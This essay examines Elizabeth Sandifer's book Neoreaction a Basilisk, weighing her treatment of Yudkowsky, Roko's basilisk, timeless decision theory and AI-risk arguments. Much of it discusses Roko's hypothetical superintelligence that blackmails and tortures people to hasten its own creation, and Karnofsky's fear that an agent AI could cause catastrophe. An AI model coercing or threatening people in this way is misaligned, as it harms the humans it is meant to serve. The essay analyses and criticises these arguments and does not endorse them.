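# Elizabeth Sandifer's Neoreaction a Basilisk as a Critique of Yudkowsky and LessWrong

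## What is Neoreaction a Basilisk, and whom is it about?

*Neoreaction a Basilisk*, by the critic Elizabeth Sandifer, is a collection of seven essays on the far right, internet culture and the end of the world. The title essay, which fills nearly half the book, first appeared in 2016, and the full collection followed in December 2017. In the title essay, Sandifer reads three writers side by side. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Mencius Moldbug and Nick Land are the two leading writers of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers. The "basilisk" is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it.

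Sandifer came to the subject from outside computing. Readers knew her for a blog project that worked through every television story of *Doctor Who* in order, and for her devotion to the poet William Blake, whose *Europe a Prophecy* was the model for her book's title. In the notice for a 2022 book talk at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, she appears as "a failed humanities academic turned blogger". She seems to have come to the subject through Land, since the acknowledgments to *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) credit an essay by Park MacDougald with introducing her to him. She explained her interest in Yudkowsky in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post of 6 May 2016 on her site Eruditorum Press. She admitted that computer science was well outside her field, but wrote that "Yudkowsky's a crackpot, and I kinda like crackpots."

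### The three subjects

Yudkowsky started out on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. Its community call themselves rationalists, in a sense unrelated to Descartes or Leibniz. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute. He set out to work out how to build an AI that is more intelligent than people but still safe for them. The history of Roko's basilisk on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, divides this problem into specifying safe goals for such a system and becoming confident in its reasoning. For goals, Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would pursue what humanity wants while leaving room for moral progress. For reasoning, he proposed timeless decision theory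 (TDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that both it and anyone predicting it carry out. Roko's basilisk grew out of these two ideas.

Mencius Moldbug is the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, a Bay Area software engineer who wrote more than a million words on his blog, Unqualified Reservations, before he retired the name. He wants a state run like a company. As Sandifer explained in a 2022 interview with Nathan J. Robinson, *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, its chief executive would hold nearly absolute power and answer at most to a board of directors, which could dismiss him and install another absolute ruler. Moldbug suggested Steve Jobs to rule California, which Sandifer takes to be partly a stunt. In Moldbug's view, the obstacle is the "Cathedral", his word for the media, the universities and the civil service, which set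 the limits of respectable opinion and move them steadily leftward.

Sandifer grants Moldbug's observation that powerful institutions set those limits, but she complains that he leaves money off the list and never confronts Marx, who she thinks should be his chief opponent. In the first excerpt she published from the 2016 draft, she counts 113 mentions of Marx across the whole blog and 469 of Hitler. She also calls Moldbug a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, a line she credits elsewhere to her colleague Jack Graham. Yarvin has kept to the corporate comparison. In a later interview that a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he described Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt as "basically national C.E.O.s" and said the trouble with democracy was its weakness.

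Nick Land is a British philosopher who belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a 1990s group with loose ties to the University of Warwick. He resigned from Warwick in 1997, moved to China and turned to the right. His essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, whose title became a second name for neoreaction, is mostly a summary of Moldbug with commentary. In the text that Le Grand Continent (2025) reproduced, Land recalls that the economist Friedrich Hayek refused the label "conservative" and called himself an Old Whig, and asks what an Old Whig could be "if not a reactionary progressive". Sandifer thinks the two neoreactionaries differ deeply in temperament, with Moldbug a utopian who has a plan and Land a pessimist who expects civilisation to end badly. In her account, Land is interested in Moldbug because Moldbug shrinks individual liberty to a right of exit, the right to say no and leave.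 She also reports that "nobody's quite sure if he's serious", since joining a far-right subculture as deadpan performance art would be in character for Land.

Sandifer acknowledged in the May 2016 post that Yudkowsky differs from the other two: "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary." She added that he explicitly rejects the philosophy. She justifies grouping him with Moldbug and Land by citing connections among them. Moldbug commented on Overcoming Bias, and the investor Peter Thiel has, by her account, funded both Moldbug and Yudkowsky. Land used a variation on the basilisk in a horror novella, and several people who wrote about Yudkowsky also wrote for or against neoreaction. These connections explain how a critic could move from one writer to the next, but they are not evidence of a shared doctrine, which is why some rationalists considered the book a smear before it was published.

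### Roko's basilisk, 2010 and after

In July 2010, the LessWrong user Roko posted an argument about what a benevolent superintelligence might do to the people who came before it. In the central passage, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, he suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reduce it, because the prospect of punishment would have led people to give more. He called this unjust and took it as a reason never to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates sooner than donations. According to the LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

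Most commenters thought the argument failed, but Roko mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, partly in capitals, that told Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the topic from the site. He later explained that he did this because people should not spread ideas that might harm those who hear them.

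The ban drew attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. A few months later an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki, a site largely hostile to Yudkowsky, and assured readers that the LessWrong crowd "really do believe that". The passage became its own article, and because LessWrong users could not discuss the matter on their own forum, that article remained the main source on it for several years. Its editors thought Roko was arguing for Yudkowsky's programme, but he was arguing against it. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and in July of that year David Auerbach wrote about it in *Slate* as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The ban ended quietly, and some time between the *Slate* article and December 2016, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* told readers that it was no longer in effect and that they were welcome to send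 curious people to a new wiki page.

The number of people who were frightened is harder to establish. The Alignment Forum page and the LessWrong post, both from Yudkowsky's side of the dispute, say that hardly anyone believed Roko and that outside reporters had only the ban as evidence. In May 2016 Sandifer largely agreed, saying that the basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it. Six years later she told Robinson that the community had gone through "an epic meltdown-panic attack". Her earlier account fits the known events better, since they consist of one reported case of nightmares and one enraged moderator, in a thread where most people thought the argument was bad.

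### How the book came out

Sandifer says she wrote the book by accident, after losing interest in a Lovecraftian short story she had been fooling around with. She emailed it in instalments to David Gerard, a friend and, by her account, the main author of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. When Gerard announced the Kickstarter on his blog on 1 May 2016, he wrote that he had begged to preview the manuscript and had then spent six months on it, "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer says in her acknowledgments that the book would not exist without him and that he pointed her towards the sources she needed.

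In *Reliable Sources*, an openly unfriendly profile of Gerard, the blogger tracingwoodgrains counts him among the "longest-standing malicious critics" of the rationalists, but admits to not being a disinterested observer. Even if "malicious" is unfair, Sandifer's guide to the material was a party to the dispute. Her quotations may still be accurate, but her stories about LessWrong need checking against the original threads.

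Sandifer began releasing the text in spring 2016, first as a 3,000-word teaser and then in a series of excerpts. The first numbered excerpt appeared on 20 April and the last on 17 May. The Kickstarter raised about $1,500 in its first twelve hours and $3,000 in its first eighteen. On its last day, at the end of May, it had raised over $13,000 but had not yet reached its final target of $14,000. In all, 708 people backed it. The campaign added extra essays as it met each target, and at $13,000 it added a magical ritual to neuter the alt-right. Backers could choose between two print editions made only for them, one in colour and one a "Conspiracy Zine" that Sandifer deliberately degraded by photocopying photocopies.

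The excerpts still online come from a draft. Sandifer sent review copies to rationalists and neoreactionaries during the campaign. In *Basilisk a Reaction*, a round-up of their responses, she wrote that a long review by the blogger nostalgebraist had prompted her to go back and fix some passages. Goodreads gives 24 June 2016 as the date of first publication, and a backer who blogs as owlectomy was reviewing the e-book by 14 July.

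The expanded edition went on sale as an e-book on 10 December 2017, under the first name Sandifer then used. Donald Trump was president by then, and she writes in her introduction that a book about far-right eccentrics had "stopped being quite as much fun and became somewhat more important". She added six essays to the title essay: "The Blind All-Seeing Eye of Gamergate", on the online harassment campaign; "Theses on a President", on Trump; "No Law for the Lions and Many Laws for the Oxen is Liberty", written with Jack Graham, on the Austrian School of economics; "Lizard People, Dear Reader", on the conspiracy theorist David Icke; "My Vagina is Haunted", on feminists who reject trans women; and "Zero to Zero", on Peter Thiel.

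### Form and purpose

Epigraphs divide the title essay into what Sandifer, in the last of the 2016 excerpts, calls "seven quasi-chapters." The published text opens with a line from a *Sesame Street* picture book about a monster waiting on the final page, followed by her premise, "Let us assume that we are fucked." She does not argue for this premise. She guesses that a second Great Depression will run into climate change and kill a large part of humanity, but allows that the cause might be a rogue AI instead.

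Sandifer then sorts the possible responses. Most people deceive themselves. Others, whom she calls decelerationists, try to hold off the end, perhaps by cutting carbon emissions or, in an obvious dig at Yudkowsky and his Harry Potter fan fiction, "by writing fanfic to conjure the AI Singularity". She expects these efforts to fail, but writes that the decelerationist "is at least engaged in a basic project of good". She mocks Yudkowsky and gives him credit within a few lines, at the very start of the essay.

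From there she moves largely by association, through the horror writer Thomas Ligotti, who sees consciousness as a cosmic misfortune, and Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In the last excerpt, for example, Sandifer goes from discussing the white nationalist's terror of invasion to looking for an account of life on the other side of it. She finds one in Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique, who described Black people under colonial rule as living with two selves, one among their own and one that they perform for whites. She adopts his term, dual consciousness, and asks whether a version of it could be worth having. Her best example is Yudkowsky, since a follower of TDT must look at every choice both from within and through the eyes of an imagined predictor. From prediction she moves to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, the standard reading of which she considers a mistake.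 William Blake takes up a long stretch near the end. She calls the destination "oblique"; owlectomy understood it to mean that rationality needs empathy and imagination to see beyond a small, closed picture of the world.

The essay's structure makes it a poor case against its subjects, and Sandifer never offered it as one. In the May 2016 post she wrote that she did not intend to provide "comprehensive refutations" of either rationalism or neoreaction, because others already had. She also said that the book summarises many of the arguments against her three subjects and adds some new ones, in the service of a "grander and more oblique design". It would therefore be unfair to fault her for every part of Yudkowsky's work that she leaves out, but the arguments she does make can be held to the usual standards.

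She also explained in that post why she had to include Yudkowsky: "I needed someone who wasn't evil." She called Moldbug's philosophy indefensible and thought Land was playing a super-villain. She thought Yudkowsky was wrong, at times in ways that deserved condemnation, but also a fun crackpot and one of the good guys, "like that Ned Stark fellow", the honourable lord in *A Game of Thrones* who is beheaded. She was already calling the rationalists a cult in 2016, with evident enjoyment, but that enjoyment had mostly gone by the time she spoke to Robinson in 2022. She now called Yudkowsky "a kind of weirdo cult leader", and made no exception for him when she summed up the people she had been describing as "very, very evil".

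## Does Roko's basilisk expose a flaw in Yudkowsky's ideas?

Sandifer describes her method of attack in the third of the 2016 excerpts on Eruditorum Press, while discussing Moldbug's essay "How Dawkins Got Pwned" ("pwned" is gamers' slang for crushingly defeated). The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads as genes do, and Moldbug turns the metaphor on him by looking for parasitic clusters of ideas. Sandifer thinks Moldbug does this badly, because he assumes that a healthy idea must be a true one. But she recognises the technique from her own readings and describes it as "a sort of conceptual infiltration of someone's thought", in which the attacker uses a thinker's own methods and systems against them.

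A critic who argues from Yudkowsky's premises doesn't need a rival theory. If those premises lead to a vengeful AI, Yudkowsky has to drop one of them or accept the result, whatever the critic believes. But this argument works only if he actually holds those premises.

### Sandifer's route to the basilisk

Sandifer sets out her argument in the fifth excerpt on Eruditorum Press, starting from Newcomb's problem. A being that can predict people perfectly shows you two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The being has already filled the boxes, so your choice cannot change what is in them. She thinks the obvious answer is to call such beings "inherently silly ideas". In her account, Yudkowsky cannot say that because he hopes a future AI will bring him back as a perfect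 simulation.

Yudkowsky therefore devised TDT, which treats your choice and the being's prediction as two runs of the same abstract computation. Sandifer says this turns free will "into a sort of self-prediction". A person who lived by TDT would make every decision as if an imaginary predictor were watching, and would wonder what the predictor thought of their shoes, job and sexual tastes. She calls this a "self-imposed panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. A believer before Milton's God is in much the same position. She writes that the basilisk follows because the theory's whole purpose is to keep Yudkowsky in "constant communion with the AI-god" that he hopes will run him forever.

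Sandifer's conclusion is friendlier to Yudkowsky than this summary suggests, since he is her best example so far of a dual consciousness worth having. Fanon's version, like the "double consciousness" that W.E.B. Du Bois described before him, came out of humiliation, and she thinks better circumstances could produce a better kind. She concedes that even a good version would hurt, because nobody can fully reconcile the two selves. One commenter under the excerpt wrote that watching yourself from outside while you decide is a fair description of avoidant personality disorder, and found it horrifying that anyone would cultivate it on purpose.

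### Newcomb's problem without a perfect predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, before Yudkowsky was born. *Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

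It also works with a predictor who makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper on a successor to TDT, set the accuracy at 99%. The average winnings are then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. Sandifer's attempt to escape the problem fails because a predictor that accurate doesn't require magic.

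Defenders of taking both boxes accept the arithmetic but deny that it should guide the choice. They follow causal decision theory, on which an agent should consider only what the act will cause. By the time you choose, the opaque box is already full or empty, and you cannot change the chance *q* that it is full. Taking only that box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The averages above use a different chance for each choice, so they treat the choice as evidence about what is in the box. On this view, one-boxers get rich only because the predictor pays people to be irrational, much as a billionaire might pay people to believe that the sky is green.

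Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards only the predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They compare the agent and predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. It makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336, and they think two-boxers make this mistake when they imagine changing their choice while the prediction stays the same. The source of the predictor's accuracy therefore matters. Someone who guessed your choice from your age might be right more than 50.05% of the time without running anything like your reasoning, and TDT would then give you no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

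Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured both and 21% one. Yudkowsky favours one box, which is a minority view among specialists, but they take the question as seriously as he does.

### What else TDT is good for

Sandifer writes that TDT's "only real virtue compared to any other" is that it has only one correct answer to Newcomb's problem. But causal decision theory also gives only one answer. If she means that TDT gives the answer Yudkowsky wants, which is to take one box, so does evidential decision theory, which tells you to do whatever you would be gladdest to learn you had done. Yudkowsky's reason for preferring TDT to evidential decision theory came from other puzzles.

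In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that causes throat abscesses and also makes people more likely to chew gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die of an abscess. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. Chewing is plainly the better choice, because gum protects the throat whether or not someone has the gene. An evidential reasoner abstains anyway, because chewing would be evidence that they carry it.

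He then builds a mirror image of Newcomb's problem. You drink one of two sodas without knowing which. One gives you an unconscious taste for chocolate ice cream and comes with a $1,000,000 prize. The other gives you an unconscious taste for vanilla and comes with no prize. Whichever soda they drank, anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Nine in ten people who choose either flavor turn out to have drunk the matching soda. An evidential reasoner eats chocolate because doing so is evidence of having drunk the soda with the prize, and so gives up $1,000 without gaining anything. Before drinking, though, the same reasoner would prefer to commit to vanilla.

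Yudkowsky also uses advance commitment to distinguish the gum and soda cases from Newcomb's problem. Even a causal reasoner would commit to taking one box before the predictor examined them, since that would cause the predictor to fill it. Nobody has a reason to commit in advance to avoiding gum. TDT gives the answer that people would commit to in each case, which is to take one box, chew the gum, and eat the vanilla. Yudkowsky tried Newcomb's problem and the soda case on four friends. Three took one box, and all four ended up with vanilla, though one had first said chocolate. Four people's answers are little evidence, but people evidently find this combination of choices natural.

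The prisoner's dilemma gives timeless decision theory (TDT) an advantage over causal decision theory. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, you and a psychological twin choose in separate rooms. If both of you cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal reasoners defect, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so each leaves with $1,000. Followers of TDT see that their twin will reason the same way, so they cooperate and each leaves with $1,000,000. Many decision theorists reject all of these answers, but Sandifer's remark leaves out most of Yudkowsky's case for the theory.

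### Is the follower of TDT always being watched?

Sandifer's account of what it is like to use the theory is more convincing. Yudkowsky writes that a timeless agent describes herself with the same diagram she would use for anyone else in her position, and "does not treat herself as a special case". Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent facing Newcomb's predictor in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, which is close to what Sandifer means by dual consciousness.

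"Self-prediction" is a less accurate description of timeless decision theory, because the agent isn't guessing what an observer expects and then acting to match it. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output". The agent compares what would follow from each possible output and picks the best, and Yudkowsky insists that she does not know her decision until she has made it.

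The panopticon does not follow either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their theory agrees with its rivals wherever an act is linked to events only because it causes them. Most choices are like that. Nobody acts on a prediction of which shoes you will buy, so a follower of TDT buys shoes like anyone else. Predictors can also be ordinary people. In one of the paper's cases, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if you mean to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can spot a lie 99% of the time. Causal and evidential reasoners both know that they would refuse to pay once they were safe, so she leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent would pay, so she takes it to town. Sandifer's panopticon requires a much more powerful predictor, one that models every choice you make. Someone who believed in such a mind would feel watched under any decision theory, as religious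 believers did long before TDT.

Sandifer's argument is stronger if Yudkowsky believes in that mind and built the theory to commune with it. But she cites no evidence for this motive in the excerpt, and the Alignment Forum says he was instead motivated by fear that people who did not understand decision theory would build AI systems whose behavior was erratic or hard to model.

### Roko's argument and the replies to it

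Roko's argument needs more than TDT. The Alignment Forum's account gives it roughly these steps:

1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
2. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and so would want people in its past to have given more money to the cause.
3. Some of those people can foresee how it will reason, well enough for its later conduct to influence them.
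4. The AI uses TDT or something similar, so it treats what they foresee as depending on what it decides.
5. It is utilitarian enough to accept an injustice for the sake of a large benefit.

It would therefore punish people who knew of the danger but kept their money, especially those who had thought of this argument, because they could best predict what it would do.

The Alignment Forum illustrates the middle steps with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice can read his code, so she learns of the threat before he exists. If Bob were a causal reasoner, she would see in the code that he would not bother to punish her after she had made her choice. The threat therefore depends on Bob's decision theory. Alice needs no exotic theory, because anyone certain that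 Bob was coming would have an ordinary causal reason to pay him. This counts against Sandifer's argument for the basilisk, which relies on the inner life of the human being.

LessWrong users mostly objected that an AI which already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone, since people have either donated towards its creation or they haven't. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument when he discussed it on Reddit in 2014. He also admitted that the objection relies on causal decision theory, and that most challenges to that theory weaken the objection too. His own challenge is among them, so the basilisk does raise a difficulty for part of his system.

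His other objections do not depend on causal decision theory. One is that Alice cannot read Bob's code. A blackmailer does best if the victim believes the threat and the blackmailer then saves the resources needed to carry it out. A future AI would have a reason to follow through only if you could tell its real threats from its bluffs, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do that. He also denied that an AI with humane goals would torture people, since torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. Either objection is enough to defeat Roko's argument, and a follower of TDT can make both.

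The remaining reply is to ignore the threat. Threats are worth making only against people who give in, so an agent who reliably ignores them should receive few. Yudkowsky gave this reply in a 2010 comment, calling it obvious that one should accept good acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, but he admitted that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of timeless decision theory. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has shown that decision theories of this kind give in to blackmail or worked out formally how to rule it out.

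Yudkowsky and Soares later tested their decision theory on a thought experiment about a letter. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and you will pay her $1,000, or it has termites and you will not pay. Evidential reasoners pay, because anyone who gets the letter and pays has a clean house. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and anyone who knows how these reasoners think can take money from them again. An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's theory refuses to pay, as does a causal reasoner.

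A decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal thinks that refusing to pay a blackmailer can be absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a blackmailer who can ruin you, wants a single dollar and will never come back. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. People who refuse may get fewer threats, but you have already been threatened. He grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's agents do better overall, since a causal reasoner proud enough to hate giving in would deter blackmailers just as well.

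His more damaging complaint is about the theory's foundations. An agent using the theory must ask what the world would be like if a fixed mathematical function gave an answer that it does not give. By ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function outputs one box, supposing that it outputs two would let you prove that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of their theory. Roko's AI would need that account, because it would have to work out what people in 2010 would have believed if its own algorithm had given a different output. The basilisk therefore draws attention to an unfinished part of Yudkowsky's decision theory, but it doesn't follow from the finished parts.

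### Why Yudkowsky banned the subject

If Yudkowsky thought the argument failed, his reaction needs explaining. In his 2010 comment, he said he was removing the post because it might give people nightmares and because it might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out threats against anyone who thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone had.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit, which the Alignment Forum quotes. He said he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. It never occurred to him that Roko's own scenario was right, but he thought some variant might be. Since nobody would benefit from reading any of them, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He also said it was foolish of him to have yelled. This account is calmer than the original comment but mostly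 consistent with it. However, in 2010 he also wrote that it takes real cleverness "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", which suggests he saw more in the idea than he later remembered.

mesh_cos, who reviewed the book on the reading site StoryGraph, accuses Sandifer of quoting Yudkowsky's admission that he was wrong and leaving out his explanation, "presumably because no one who reads will check". The reviewer compares Roko to someone who suspects that a certain incantation sets off a nuclear explosion and posts it online for others to try. On that account, Yudkowsky could delete the post without believing a word of it. If the book does omit this, it leaves out the best evidence against reading the ban as a confession of belief.

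Widespread panic would suggest that Yudkowsky's followers felt bound by the basilisk's reasoning. In 2022 Sandifer described a general meltdown, but the only support she offered Robinson was Yudkowsky's comment in capitals. She already knew of that comment in 2016, when she played down the panic on Eruditorum Press.

### Pascal's wager

Sandifer also told Robinson that Roko was "basically just reinventing Pascal's Wager". Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God requires little sacrifice and may win an eternity of happiness, so it is a good bet even if God probably does not exist. The two arguments are alike in weighing a small sacrifice now against a vast reward or punishment from a being nobody has seen. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on the affair, traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and treats the forum's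 expectations of a superintelligence as "implicit religion" in a community that openly derides explicit religion.

However, the comparison to Pascal's wager misrepresents Roko's reasoning, because Roko wanted to persuade his readers to stop the project, not to believe in something as Pascal did. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that someone who says "if we build this, it will torture us" may be arguing against building it. According to the same post, RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as a futurist Pascal's wager that people used to win converts or donations, but never named anyone who had used it that way.

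Sandifer's retelling makes the two arguments look more alike than they are. In her version, the AI decides that the people who failed to help it were evil and tortures them forever, as a wrathful god might. Roko's AI punishes people because the expectation of punishment would have brought in money. Without that step, the argument no longer involves decision theory, so it can't expose a flaw in TDT.

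The two threats also call for different responses. People cannot affect whether Pascal's God exists, and a sceptic is no safer for never having heard of the wager. Roko's AI would exist only if people built it, and it would have most reason to threaten those who had thought about it. Someone who took the argument seriously could therefore protect everyone by helping to make sure that nobody built it, as Roko proposed.

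## Is the book right to dismiss AI risk as science fiction?

Roko's argument rests on the assumption that someone will one day build a superintelligence. Sandifer has also attacked that assumption, and Yudkowsky's standing to make it, with objections that don't depend on decision theory. In May 2016 she wrote on Eruditorum Press that he was an AI scholar with "literally no significant accomplishments" in the field. The book's blurb on Goodreads portrays him as a crank who thinks "preventing his ideas for sci-fi novels from becoming reality" matters more than preventing malaria. In 2022 she told Robinson that Yudkowsky writes science fiction, passes it off as scholarship, and doesn't describe anything that is happening in AI research.

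Sandifer is less dismissive in the title essay, where she concedes near the start that a rogue AI might bring about the end. But the StoryGraph reviewer mesh_cos complains that she later calls Yudkowsky "too science-fiction-y".

### Yudkowsky's qualifications

Sandifer told Robinson that Yudkowsky has no computer science qualifications, has never built an AI, doesn't understand how AI works on a technical level and, as far as she knows, cannot code. Much of this fits his record. Watkins (2025) reports in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile *New Statesman* profile, that he left mainstream schooling after burning out at about eleven. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence himself, starting with his own programming language, and never built one. The institute billed him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI" when it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky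 AI-Foom Debate* (2013), but it was his employer, and "Friendly AI" was his own name for AI whose goals are compatible with ours.

He also misjudged the technology that mattered most, the neural networks that today's AI systems run on. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025) that he was highly sceptical of them for years, though he has since admitted the mistake. A degree might not have prevented it, because mainstream AI researchers at the time saw little potential in neural networks either.

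Collier, a rationalist but a critical one, nevertheless calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about his institute's research, but credited the institute with publicising and sharpening the problem of value alignment, or how to give an AI goals that match human values. It found that the institute was writing about this in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were. Sandifer's remark about accomplishments is therefore right if she means working systems or algorithms, but wrong if identifying a research problem counts.

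Credentials matter most when readers have to take someone's word. If Yudkowsky predicts that a certain training method will fail, a layperson can't check and has good reason to prefer the word of people who have used it. But readers can examine his argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources that humans need, and his schooling has no bearing on whether its steps follow. The warning also no longer depends on his standing. A disappointed reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum begins *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by recalling that in 2023 many respected AI researchers signed a statement that AI posed a significant risk of human extinction.

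The complaint about credentials extends to physics. mesh_cos says that Sandifer, like most early critics, cites Yudkowsky's posts on quantum mechanics as the mark of a dilettante without naming an error in them. If so, she missed a fair objection, which is that Yudkowsky is too certain of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Plenty of people take many-worlds seriously, but he thinks the case for it is open-and-shut. Scott Alexander, defending him in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* on the blog Slate Star Codex, called this potentially the strongest of four common criticisms.

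### The charity evaluator's verdict

In the same 2016 post, Sandifer wrote that a "major charity watchdog" had found that donating to Yudkowsky's institute would probably harm the institute's mission. The watchdog was GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, gave this verdict in a LessWrong post in May 2012. GiveWell stood behind his decision not to recommend the institute, but he asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone.

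Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" AI would probably cause a catastrophe. He put the chance above 90% if the institute switched one on, even after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its argument that the AI's goals were safe. He reasoned that a small error anywhere could be fatal and that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to you. A far more intelligent program could work the same way, calculating which action best achieves some goal and reporting it without carrying it out. Karnofsky called this kind of program a "tool" and a program that carries out the action itself an "agent". He accused the institute of assuming that advanced AI must be an agent, and so of encouraging the more dangerous kind. Finally, he thought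 there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, since more specialised systems might transform the world before any sudden leap to superintelligence.

His complaints about the organisation were blunter. It had few impressive endorsements and published little, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

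Sandifer reports Karnofsky's conclusion fairly. He did write that withholding money from the institute was "likely better for its mission than donating to it", although he thought it far more likely that the institute's work would have no effect either way. But his review doesn't support the view that the danger is imaginary. His fear of switching on a "Friendly" AI assumes that such a machine could wipe people out, and he considered reducing extinction risks a fairly promising cause for donors.

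Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 as head of Open Philanthropy, he explained that he had once expected any important topic to have its experts, and assumed that if they ignored Yudkowsky, they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky thought very similar to the institute's, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. It drew a good deal of praise instead, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that value alignment was a problem.

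Karnofsky concluded that no existing field held the relevant expertise, so the lack of expert endorsements was weaker evidence than he had thought. He also lost some confidence in his distinction between tools and agents, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Later events support this second change, since Collier reports that every major AI lab is openly trying to build systems that can form goals and carry out long plans.

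Open Philanthropy later funded the institute, by then called MIRI, despite continuing doubts. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work. They found it nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from one paper that impressed its reviewer. The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised might produce a comparable amount in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, partly to recognize MIRI's early work on alignment and partly in case its own assessment was wrong.

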